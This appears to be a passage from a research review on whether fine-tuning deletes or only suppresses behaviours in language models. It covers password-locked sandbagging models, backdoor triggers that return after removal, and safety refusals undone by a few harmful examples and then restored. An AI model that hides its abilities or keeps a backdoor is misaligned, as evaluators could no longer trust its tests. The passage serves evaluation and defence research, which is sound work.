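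Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations also quickly improved the locked models' performance on the third writing task, explaining mistakes in code, though training on the reference explanations never fully restored it. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, had a similar effect. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their full ability.

In another test, demonstrations from only one subject also raised performance in other subjects, even in models that had a different password for each subject. The demonstrations could hardly have taught the content of the other subjects, so the gain there must have come from ability the models already had. On MMLU, the size of the gain depended on which subject the demonstrations came from.

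Some of the recovery did not depend on good demonstrations. On two of the four tasks, training a locked model on the weak model's own poor answers slightly improved its accuracy, which suggests that almost any further training can partly unlock such a model. For the BRIEF tag, the control with shuffled tags would detect this effect.

The number of demonstrations needed to restore an ability also depends on how it was hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Models that were locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned the functions first and were locked later. A fixed rule such as "suppressed if it returns within ten examples" could therefore classify two models differently even though both still had the whole ability.

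These experiments show that reverse fine-tuning can reveal an ability that is present. They do not show that it would correctly identify a missing one, because the locked models had lost no ability and still performed well when given the password. They also do not show that a condition can survive later training, since unlocking would work equally well on a model that could no longer detect the password. To test this, a researcher would have to train a locked model to ignore its password, then retrain it briefly on examples of both kinds and see whether the password regained its effect.

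The eleven password-locked models that Le, Tan and Williams-King built, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, offer a possible explanation for the fast returns. They found a direction in the hidden state along which the locked and unlocked conditions differ. In one small model, the hidden state's position along it was −28 without the password and +68 with it. They then set this position by hand, without changing any weights. If m is the fraction of the distance from locked to unlocked, the position is

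−28 + 96m.

Accuracy stayed low until m reached about 0.61, at a position of roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, where m is 0.29, recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy. Across the eleven models, setting the position to its unlocked value at a few layers recovered 94% to 101%, about as much as fine-tuning did.

If a lock works like a switch, a few examples may be enough to flip it, which would explain how one demonstration can restore a complex skill. In that case, training might also move the BRIEF model halfway to the switching point without shortening any answers, and D would still be near zero. The tester should therefore also record the probability the model assigns to the correct answers in held-out pairs, since that can change before the behaviour does.

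*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* describes fine-tuning as a strong method for recovering hidden abilities and the most widely adopted one, but the models used to test it may have been too easy to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on such models shows that the knowledge was poorly hidden and not that the method is strong. It describes models trained in stages to withhold knowledge, with one stage making them more resistant to prompting and another making them more resistant to further training. A model can therefore retain knowledge that brief fine-tuning does not readily bring out, so slow recovery does not show that the knowledge is gone.

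### Removed triggers that regain their effect

Research on backdoors provides the closest match to a surviving condition. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which serves as the condition, and then does something its attacker chose. Defenders try to remove the trigger's effect by training the model further or removing suspicious neurons, and usually count the defence as successful if the trigger stops working.

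Min and colleagues questioned whether removal methods eliminate a trigger's effect. They trained image classifiers with four kinds of trigger, each of which made the classifier assign one fixed label. They applied several removal methods, then briefly retrained each classifier on a few triggered images with that label, fewer than 1% of the number of triggered images used in the original training. They gave the same retraining to a comparison classifier that had never learned the trigger.

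The table shows how often classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave triggered images the planted label. Each range covers the results for the four kinds of trigger, each averaged over three runs.

| Classifier | Before brief retraining | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, never learned the trigger | 0.6–0.9% | 0.2–8.1% |
| After one of five standard removal methods | 0–5.8% | 54.9–100% |
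| After training on the real trigger with correct labels | 0.5–3.4% | 0.4–4.9% |
| After path-aware minimization, a new removal method | 1.1–4.9% | 2.7–8.3% |

Before retraining, all of these classifiers look safe. Afterwards, the trigger works on at least 55% of images in every classifier cleaned by a standard method, and on at most about 8% in the comparison. The retraining images alone cannot explain this difference, which means much of the original pathway must have survived. The classifiers still label 91% to 94% of ordinary images correctly, so the trigger itself has regained its influence, rather than the classifiers having learned to give the planted label to everything.

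Recovery varied with the trigger and the removal method. In a second series, where triggered images made up 10% of the original training data instead of 5%, the behaviour returned to only 32% for one combination of trigger and method. That is far above the comparison's 8%, but a tester who expected the full effect to return would see it as a failed recovery.

The third row is harder to interpret. Here Min and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the exact trigger, and they trained the classifier to give the correct label when it was present. Brief retraining then restored almost nothing, as expected if the pathway had been deleted. However, the defence had also trained the classifier to resist the trigger, and retraining had to overcome that resistance first. The comparison classifier had no such training. An intact pathway could therefore give the same result if the trained resistance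 was strong enough. Similarly, the small language models of Luo and colleagues relearned slowly while their hidden states were still intact.

Min and colleagues looked for further evidence in the weights. They mixed the weights W₀ of the classifier with the backdoor and the weights W₁ of the cleaned one:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁.

At t = 1 the mixture is the cleaned classifier, and lowering t moves it back towards the original. After a standard removal method, the trigger worked on more than 20% of images once t fell below 0.5. After training on the real trigger, the trigger had almost no effect until t fell below 0.2, when the mixture was more than 80% original. Training on the real trigger had moved the classifier further from the state in which the trigger works. A greater distance in the weights makes the behaviour less likely to return quickly, but it cannot show whether the classifier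 still detects the trigger.

Path-aware minimization aims for the same distance without knowing the real trigger, using a reconstruction of it instead. It calculates each adjustment at a point partway back to the original weights. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) points out that the reconstruction works poorly for some kinds of trigger, so the good results in the table may not hold for those. It also describes the traces of the trigger left in supposedly cleaned models as an unsolved problem for current defences.

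Language models show a similar separation between recognising a trigger and acting on it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to use software tools and to take a harmful action in response to a trigger such as a particular language or place name. They also trained it to write a set phrase when it recognised the trigger, so they could measure recognition separately from the harmful action. They then trained the model on a second, unrelated trigger with its own response.

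In more than half of 115 experiments, this later training removed the first trigger's harmful effect. In 15 the effect persisted, and in 10 it survived in part. In the other 19, the first trigger produced the second trigger's response. A tester who measured only the original response would have counted the effect as removed in those 19, although the model still detected the trigger and acted on it. The BRIEF tag's effect could change in the same way, for example by making answers more formal instead of shorter. Before retraining, the developer should compare tagged and untagged answers for differences other than length.

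Huang and colleagues also trained models to acknowledge the second trigger but decline the harmful action. The three models they tested this way still recognised the trigger every time but almost never took the action. Separately, they examined one model that had stopped responding to its first trigger. Words related to that trigger were still among those its middle layers promoted most strongly, even though the final output was harmless. These traces of the trigger suggest suppression, but only an attempt to restore the behaviour could show whether the model can still use them.

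A limited literature search found no study of language models that runs this restoration test with a comparison model, as Min and colleagues did for images. In the closest experiment, He, Jiang and colleagues taught a model to cheat when given a cue, trained the habit away and then brought back about half of it. They had no comparison model that had never learned to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much of the restored cheating was new learning.

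### Models trained by reward

In the BRIEF example, the developer removed the behaviour by rewarding long answers. The experiments with letters, stories and image triggers instead used training on examples or disabled parts of the network. Training with rewards may cause a different kind of damage, because the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating someone else's.

Le, Tan and Williams-King come closest to testing this. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to reward a 1.5-billion-parameter model for wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation and for correct answers otherwise. They varied the wording of the cue and tested the model on wordings it had not seen. Its accuracy was 85% without a cue and 4% with one. Setting a few positions in the hidden state to the values they take without the cue recovered about 99% of the difference, compared with 10%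 for a random direction.

The result suggests that rewards can also hide an ability behind a simple switch. But the switch's direction differed from the one in password-locked models, so findings about one kind of training may not apply to the other. The model had also never lost its conditional behaviour. It still responded to the cue, and the experiment made it answer correctly anyway. The search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that used rewards to remove a conditional behaviour and then tried to restore it by brief fine-tuning.

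Greenblatt and colleagues used rewards for the opposite purpose, to unlock models that had been locked through imitation training. In one method, a locked model wrote 640 answers in each round and trained on the best 64. After 50 rounds, this had recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well for mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Reverse training by reward might work for the BRIEF tag if the model still answers 9% of tagged prompts briefly, but if it never does, the developer needs written examples.

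A developer can partly fill the gap in the research with a trial on a small model. The developer would teach the model to respond to an invented tag, then reward long answers until the tag stopped working, saving copies along the way. Retraining each copy on the same few pairs, alongside a comparison model, would show how quickly the tag starts working again after a known amount of reward training. The developer would also test a second model trained for much longer at a high learning rate, which is more likely to have destroyed the pathway. This would show whether the procedure can tell the two models apart.

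## What the loss and return of refusals shows

A chat model's refusals are also conditional behaviour, because they depend on whether the request is harmful. The conditional effect D is therefore the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. Most studies report only the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so they omit the refusal rate on harmless requests.

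BRIEF is a fixed word, but whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning. Good test pairs therefore need harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room.

If fine-tuning on a few examples makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, its ability to comply must have survived the safety training, because so few examples cannot teach everything the new answers contain. This doesn't show whether the fine-tuning deleted the refusal pathway or only suppressed it. Testing that requires a second experiment that trains the model to refuse again.

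### Refusals lost after a few examples

The finding that a few examples can undo refusals goes back to *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat. The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

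| Model | Before | After 10 harmful examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

None of the training examples appeared in the test, and ten examples could hardly have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the content of harmful answers in 11 categories. The experiment in effect applied reverse fine-tuning to safety training, and it showed that safety training had suppressed the model's compliance with harmful requests without deleting it.

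Ordinary data had a weaker effect. After one pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. With Dolly, a similar dataset, the rates reached 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively.

Qi and colleagues also mixed refusals into the harmful training data. With 100 examples of each, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the refusals. This shows that refusals can limit the damage during fine-tuning, but not whether a model that has already stopped refusing still has the pathway for refusing.

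### A hundred ordinary examples, then ten refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ran the experiment in both directions. They made two safer variants of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, by training it further on refusals of harmful prompts. Align-256 used 256 of these examples and Align-10k about 10,000. They then fine-tuned all three models on ordinary Alpaca examples and measured attack success on instructions collected by Qi and colleagues.

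| Model | Before | After 100 ordinary examples | After 5,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Align-256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Align-10k | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the effect is far larger than the likely variation between seeds. The effect also appeared with Dolly and with Qwen2.5 7B, a model from another developer. A version of Llama trained to refuse on ranked pairs of answers, instead of by imitation, went from 0% to 67.0%.

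The losses are much larger than the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues measured with ordinary data. Harsher training may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues made five passes at a higher learning rate, and Qi and colleagues found that higher rates generally do more damage.

They also checked whether a few unusual examples were responsible. Earlier researchers had blamed examples whose gradients, the weight changes they would cause, conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues therefore ranked the Alpaca examples by conflict and trained on the 100 with the least. Under one ranking method, this reduced the damage but did not prevent it, with attack success reaching 53% to 55% in the three models, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples.

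A small number of safety examples restored the refusals. Ten were enough to return attack success to 0% after fine-tuning on the 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Both results held for the Llama and Qwen models.

Guo and colleagues also restored many refusals without any training by making each answer begin with a fixed apology. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in Align-10k and from 85.7% to 34.9% in Align-256. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must have retained that knowledge.

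The fall alone is weak evidence, because people usually follow an apology with a refusal, and any model trained on ordinary text may do the same. The difference between the variants is more informative because they received the same ordinary examples and the same apology, so some effect of Align-10k's extra safety training probably remained. That effect could still be just a stronger tendency to continue an apology with a refusal, whatever the request.

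### The proposed break near the output

Guo and colleagues explain the loss and return of refusals as a routing problem. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to represent harmful content, safety training connects those representations to refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning then disrupts the connection in the last few layers. If they are right, fine-tuning suppresses only the end of the pathway and leaves the early stages intact.

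Part of their evidence is sharpness, or how strongly a small change in the weights can affect refusals. For each block of weights, they calculated the gradient g of the log probability of a refusal on each harmful prompt, averaged the matrices ggᵀ, and took the largest eigenvalue λ. A change of size α in the most sensitive direction shifts the model's output probabilities by roughly ½λα². After 100 ordinary examples, λ had risen 11.2-fold in one block of weights in the last layer, compared with only 1.2-fold in a similar test with science questions.

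The rise in sharpness may be a consequence of the lost refusals rather than their cause. If a refusal has probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to the refusal's score is 1 − p. When p falls from 0.99 to 0.20, that gradient rises from 0.01 to 0.80, and its square grows 6,400-fold. Any training that makes refusals unlikely can therefore raise λ. Sharpness was also low before the collapse, because safety training had cut it about a hundredfold in most layers. The location of the change is better evidence for the account, because λ rose only near the output and kept falling in the middle layers.

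Guo and colleagues then applied the model's final layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which opening words scored highest at each layer. In the fine-tuned model, refusal words still rose in score through the middle and late layers, but words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. This resembles the two-feature model in which the tag kept its weight but a stronger cue outweighed it. However, the analysis covers only harmful prompts, and if refusal words rise just as much on harmless ones, their scores don't show whether the model still responds to the condition.

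For causal evidence, Guo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one model into another during a run. They measured the margin m, the highest score of any refusal word minus the highest score of any compliant opening, and calculated the effect of a patch at layer ℓ as

effect(ℓ) = (m after patch − m of recipient) / (m of donor − m of recipient).

Copying the last layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one gave an effect of 96.9%.

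The 96.9% effect is almost guaranteed. After the last of these layers, the model only rescales the state and multiplies it by the weights of the final linear layer. If fine-tuning had left those two steps unchanged, the effect would have been exactly 100%, whatever had gone wrong earlier. The result therefore shows mainly that fine-tuning changed the two steps very little.

In the more useful reverse patch, Guo and colleagues copied the fine-tuned model's last state into the safe model, and the refusal margin became negative. This is the same as attaching the original final linear layer to the fine-tuned model's hidden states. Because it did not bring refusals back, the fault must lie in the states that reach the final layer, not in that layer's weights. Last-layer retraining could test whether a newly fitted layer can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in those states.

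Patches had larger effects at later layers. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the late layers are responsible, but the effect has to approach 100% by the last layer wherever the damage occurred. Each patch also changes only one position, so later layers can still draw on the unpatched positions through attention. This weakens early patches even if the damage occurred in the early states.

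### What an attack success rate of zero leaves open

Guo and colleagues do not report how often any of their models refuse harmless requests, so the experiment does not show that the conditional behaviour returned.

Invented numbers for harmless requests show how much this could matter. Suppose Align-10k at first refused 5% of them, then 1% after the ordinary examples and 60% after the ten safety examples. With the measured attack success rates, D goes from 0.95 to 0.394 and then to 0.40. The recovered fraction is

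R = (0.40 − 0.394) / (0.95 − 0.394) ≈ 0.01,

although attack success has returned to exactly its original level.

Guo and colleagues describe the training data for Align-10k as harmful prompts with refusals, so the extra training may have made the model refuse too much even before the ordinary fine-tuning.

They measured general ability before and after restoring refusals. In the models that had received 5,000 ordinary examples and then 50 safety examples, most scores changed little. This gives limited reassurance, because the standard versions of these tests in the software they used compare the probabilities of fixed answer options, so a model that would refuse every question in conversation could still get them right. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 66.5% to 55.8% in Llama's Align-10k and from 78.6% to 65.5% in Qwen's, which suggests a side effect. The refusals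 may have pushed the models towards answering "no".

Training can reward both halves of the behaviour. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, set out to restore refusals in VibeThinker-3B, a small model that had become less safe during training on reasoning. They used 30 training prompts and a reward between 0 and 1. For a harmless request, the reward is (h − 1)/4, where h is the helpfulness of the answer on a scale of 1 to 5. For a harmful one, it is

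0.75 · (5 − a)/4 + 0.25 · (5 − t)/4,

where a and t score the harmfulness of the answer and of the written reasoning on the same scale. A model that refuses everything earns full marks on the harmful prompts and nothing on the harmless ones.

This training reduced unsafe output and largely preserved accuracy in mathematics. Latif and colleagues caution that the same model judged the answers in training and testing, so they have not yet confirmed the gain independently. They also cite earlier work in which adding safety demonstrations made Llama models refuse too many harmless requests, so the concern about the ten safety examples is realistic.

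### How selective the damage was

The routing account implies that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the rest of the model mostly intact. But in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of general ability as mild.

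Losses in refusals and MMLU score are hard to compare as raw percentages, so the table gives the share each model lost of its original refusals and of its original MMLU points above 25%. The model in the last row received a low-rank update (LoRA).

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Refusals lost | MMLU score above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 100 examples, all weights | 74% | 31% |
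| Llama Align-10k | 100 examples, all weights | 60% | 42% |
| Qwen Align-10k | 100 examples, all weights | 68% | 10% |
| Llama Align-256 | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 59% | 5% |

The damage to Llama's Align-10k removed 60% of its refusals, but also more than two-fifths of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU. General disruption may therefore explain some of the lost refusals.

Qwen provides better support for the routing account, but the best case is Llama's Align-256 after 5,000 examples with LoRA, which lost more than half of its refusals and almost none of its general knowledge. A model like this is better for studying the refusal pathway, because a slow return of refusals in a badly damaged model would be hard to interpret.

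The LoRA results also show that fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples does not always cause a collapse. Attack success in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 6.2% before fine-tuning to 2.4% after 100 examples, while MMLU stayed at 68.2%. After 5,000 examples, attack success rose to 44.8%. Guo and colleagues conclude that restricting the update delays the loss of refusals but does not prevent it.

The content of the ordinary examples also matters. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. This harmed safety far less than training on the human-written answers, and with Dolly the model became slightly safer after one pass before its safety declined a little. The fine-tuning process was the same in both cases, so the new content of the answers probably caused most of the loss. A copy of the model fine-tuned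 on its own answers is therefore a useful control for separating the effect of new content from that of further training.

### Refusals that depend on the prompt template

The strongest evidence that refusals can survive ordinary fine-tuning comes from a test that involves no retraining. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics and varied the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's request. One template added only the markers that the chat model expects. Another also included a safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful but safe. They repeated the training with three seeds and tested every model under both templates on 400 harmful requests.

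| Template used in fine-tuning | Attack success, plain template | Attack success, template with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0% |
| Plain | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| With safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Each fine-tuned model complied more often under the template used in its training. The model in the last row was fine-tuned on mathematics with the safety prompt always present, and the prompt then protected it much less than it protected the other model. Including the safety prompt in fine-tuning therefore made the model less safe when the prompt was used afterwards.

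For each seed, all the results in a row come from the same weights. If fine-tuning had deleted the refusal pathway, changing the surrounding text could not have brought the refusals back. The model trained with the safety prompt still refused 93% of harmful requests under the plain template, so most of its pathway was intact. Jain and colleagues saw something similar in a model that could no longer count a letter when the task had one name but could still count it when the task had either of two other names.

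Lyu and colleagues also tested the model trained with the plain template on new mathematics problems. It solved 30.0% with the safety prompt and 33.4% with the plain template, so the safety prompt did not make it refuse everything. But mathematics problems are easy to tell apart from harmful requests, so this result does not show how the model would handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

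Testing refusals under only one template can also mislead. A tester who uses only the template from fine-tuning may wrongly conclude that refusals are gone, while one who uses only a different template may miss a serious loss. It makes sense to test several templates before retraining anything.

Whether a model reasons before answering can also affect how often its answers are unsafe. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that can use the same weights either to write out their reasoning first or to answer directly. With reasoning switched on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 16.4% to 18.9% in the 4-billion-parameter one. A model may also give harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, so a test of restored refusals should score both.

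These effects may arise partly because chat models decide whether to refuse very late in the prompt. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the chat template's closing markers, which normally come between the user's request and the answer. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. The drop was smaller in Llama 2 7B, from 100% to 85.3%, and in Qwen2 7B, from 98.0% to 81.3%.

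### Whether the model still recognises harm

If refusals depend on those closing markers, the model may represent harmfulness somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at two positions, the last word of the request and the last marker before the answer. At each position, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then took the unusual cases, such as harmful requests that the model answered, and calculated

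s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless),

where h is the hidden state and the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive s means that the request looks more like a refused harmful one.

Harmful requests mostly had a positive s at their last word, even when the model went on to answer them. At the last marker, s mostly matched whether the model then refused or answered. The hidden state therefore mainly reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse a few positions later.

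To test whether these signals affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues added a direction for harmfulness or one for refusal to the hidden states. In Llama 3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction up to 100%. This alone would not show that the directions have different meanings, so the researchers also appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was supposed to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In Qwen2 7B, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although a refusal would also look like this.

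They then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the request hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal signal. This fits suppression, since the first stage of the pathway still works after the refusals stop.

Models sometimes accept harmful requests without recognising the harm. Zhao and colleagues used the sign of the harmfulness signal to classify harmful requests that models had accepted without any adversarial fine-tuning. This method identified 93.9% of them as harmful in Llama 2 7B, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 8B and 54.6% in Qwen2 7B. A tester should therefore measure the signal on the same requests before and after refusals disappear, to distinguish a broken connection between the signal and refusal from a failure to recognise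 harm in the first place.

*HARC* (2026) adds some support for a break near the output. It reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Guo and colleagues used, the directions for harmfulness and refusal differ most in the late layers. If the two are already separate there, fine-tuning could weaken refusal without changing the harmfulness direction much.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) examines how the prediction error of Llama 3 8B changes as the model's weights move in selected directions. Fine-tuning on a task altered this pattern by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general data. The small change for harmful content suggests that fine-tuning left much of what the model had learned about it intact. But this comparison does not measure refusals, and a small overall change could still include a large change in one part of the model, such as the one Guo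 and colleagues found in the last layer.

### Restoring refusals with a single example

Fewer than ten safety examples can restore refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten passes on one refusal of a general question about getting around security checks.

| Model | Original attack success | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
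|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Each model returned to roughly its own earlier rate, so the final rates fall in the same order as the original ones. This is what one would expect if each model had recovered its previous way of deciding what to refuse. If the example had only taught the models to refuse everything, all three would have ended near 0%. The same was true after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, which left final rates of 0%, 17.0% and 10.6%.

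All three models ended slightly below their original rates, so the example may also have made them somewhat more likely to refuse in general.

Training on a refusal about one topic can also restore refusals on others. When Zhang and colleagues used a refusal about a single topic to repair Llama 2 7B, attack success across all topics fell from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%, depending on the topic. One refusal about privacy cannot teach a model what counts as harmful in malware or fraud, so either the model still had its old pathway, or it connected a general idea of harm from pretraining to refusals for the first time.

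The method used more information than "one example" suggests, however. Zhang and colleagues chose the main example from 256 candidates, using a procedure that favoured examples that restored the original model's behaviour on harmful requests and had little effect on ordinary tasks. A developer without access to the original model could not choose an example this way. But examples from other sources worked almost as well, so careful selection explains only a small part of the result.

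Zhang and colleagues explain the speed by comparing the gradients of different refusals. A few directions contain most of each gradient, and the main directions for a single general refusal overlap with those for the whole set by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on different refusals therefore changes the weights in nearly the same way. This similarity would help to restore a suppressed pathway, but it would also occur if every example just made an apology more likely, whatever the request.

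The scores on harmless tasks make the second explanation less likely. Llama 3.1 8B models that had learned database queries, mathematics or summarising kept those skills unchanged after the repair. Llama 2 7B kept its score on MT-bench, a test with open-ended answers in which frequent refusals would have lowered the score. Most of these requests are clearly harmless, so borderline cases remain untested. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of correction directly to the weights and made it too strong, the model did begin to refuse harmless requests.

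Restoring refusals also works in larger models. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 through the company's fine-tuning service, which requires at least ten examples. Attack success fell from 96.4% to 0%. In a milder case, where training on database queries had weakened refusals, attack success fell from 12.4% to 0% and MMLU was almost unchanged at 86.4%. Guo and colleagues, whose models had seven or eight billion parameters, leave open whether their account of the late layers applies to much larger models.

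Restored refusals can also cover fewer kinds of harmful request than the original ones. Lyu and colleagues added safety examples to their mathematics training and brought attack success almost to zero on harmful requests similar in style to those examples. They then tried 100 requests that combined harmful content with mathematics problems. The original model had refused nearly all of these, but the fine-tuned model often complied. Refusals may therefore have only partly recovered even when attack success on direct requests is 0%, so the test set should include harmful requests that look unlike the retraining examples.

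Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report using the same few refusals to train a comparison model that had never had safety training. Such a model may also learn to refuse quickly. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that base models already refuse some harmful requests and contain a direction for refusal. Qi and colleagues cite work in which training on a mixture that included refusals made the first Llama model safer, although it had no safety training to restore. The quick return of refusals is therefore good evidence that the model can still recognise harm, but weaker evidence that the connection safety training built between recognising harm and refusing has survived.

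## Telling restored behaviour from newly taught behaviour

The main objection to reverse fine-tuning is that it may teach the behaviour it is supposed to restore. A pretrained language model can already write short answers, and it can learn a simple rule from a handful of examples. If eight training pairs make the BRIEF tag work again, the old pathway may have survived, or training may have created a new one.

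The size of the improvement after training does not reliably show whether a behaviour was restored or newly taught. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to hide part of their ability, and another team tried to identify those models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored every such model's full ability, similar to what Greenblatt and colleagues had found with their password-locked models. But an unusually large gain after training was only a fairly good sign of hidden ability, and it risked false alarms. Even when the second team could train the models, it classified only two of five correctly.

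### Counting the examples each model needs

One reply to the objection is to compare how many examples the model under test and the comparison model need. The developer chooses a target for D, retrains separate copies of both on increasing numbers of pairs, and notes the smallest number that reaches the target. The sample-efficiency ratio is then

ratio = pairs the comparison model needs / pairs the model under test needs.

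The table gives invented results for the BRIEF tag.

| Target for D | Pairs, model under test | Pairs, comparison model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 12 | 36 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |

The ratio shrinks as the target rises, because the last improvements depend on details that both models have to learn from the examples. Half of the original model's D is a reasonable target to fix in advance, since it is well above measurement noise. If the comparison model never reaches the target, the test gives only a lower bound on the ratio. For example, if the model under test needs 8 pairs and the comparison model still fails with 64, the ratio is more than 8.

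Luo and colleagues instead counted the training steps a model needed before it first produced the dropped rules 45% of the time, where full recovery would be 50%, and compared this with the count for a randomly initialised network. They also reset the optimiser's running averages of earlier weight changes so that momentum from the fine-tuning could not affect the result. Steps were a fair measure there because the models trained on newly generated text throughout. A model that repeats the same eight pairs for 100 steps gets far less information than one that sees new pairs at every step, so for the BRIEF tag it is better to vary the number of pairs and keep the number of steps constant.

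*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) criticises relearning times for lacking a reliable baseline. A comparison model provides one. The paper also notes that some training methods deliberately slow later fine-tuning, which would lower the ratio even if the behaviour's pathway were intact. The ratio can also fall below 1 when training isn't intended to have this effect, as it did for three of the four levels of rules in Luo and colleagues' longest fine-tuning run.

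A ratio well above 1 is therefore good evidence that something useful survived, but a ratio near 1 is weak evidence either way. Intermediate values, such as the 1.5 in the slower counting experiment by Jain and colleagues, are hard to interpret without repeated runs.

### Testing on facts the examples could not teach

Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, then ask about others that nobody could work out from the first set. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help a model date the release of Pac-Man. If the model can again answer questions about the second set, it cannot have learned those answers from the retraining examples. This test does not require comparing learning speeds.

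The method relies on the assumption that unlearning hid both sets of facts in a similar way. For instance, a general tendency to avoid correct answers about dates would affect both sets, so training against it on one should also weaken it on the other.

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of information. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model trained in a world where the other year was correct. In symbols, with θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer, the condition is

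I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so accuracy on the second set of facts serves as an estimate.

They mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic subjects, and hazardous technical knowledge. The fourth contained randomly generated names and birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others, then repeated this with a different split. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the test would not just measure the effect of one format.

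They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while training it normally on other text. RMU disturbs the hidden states that the unwanted material produces. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger chose settings that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep, and calculated

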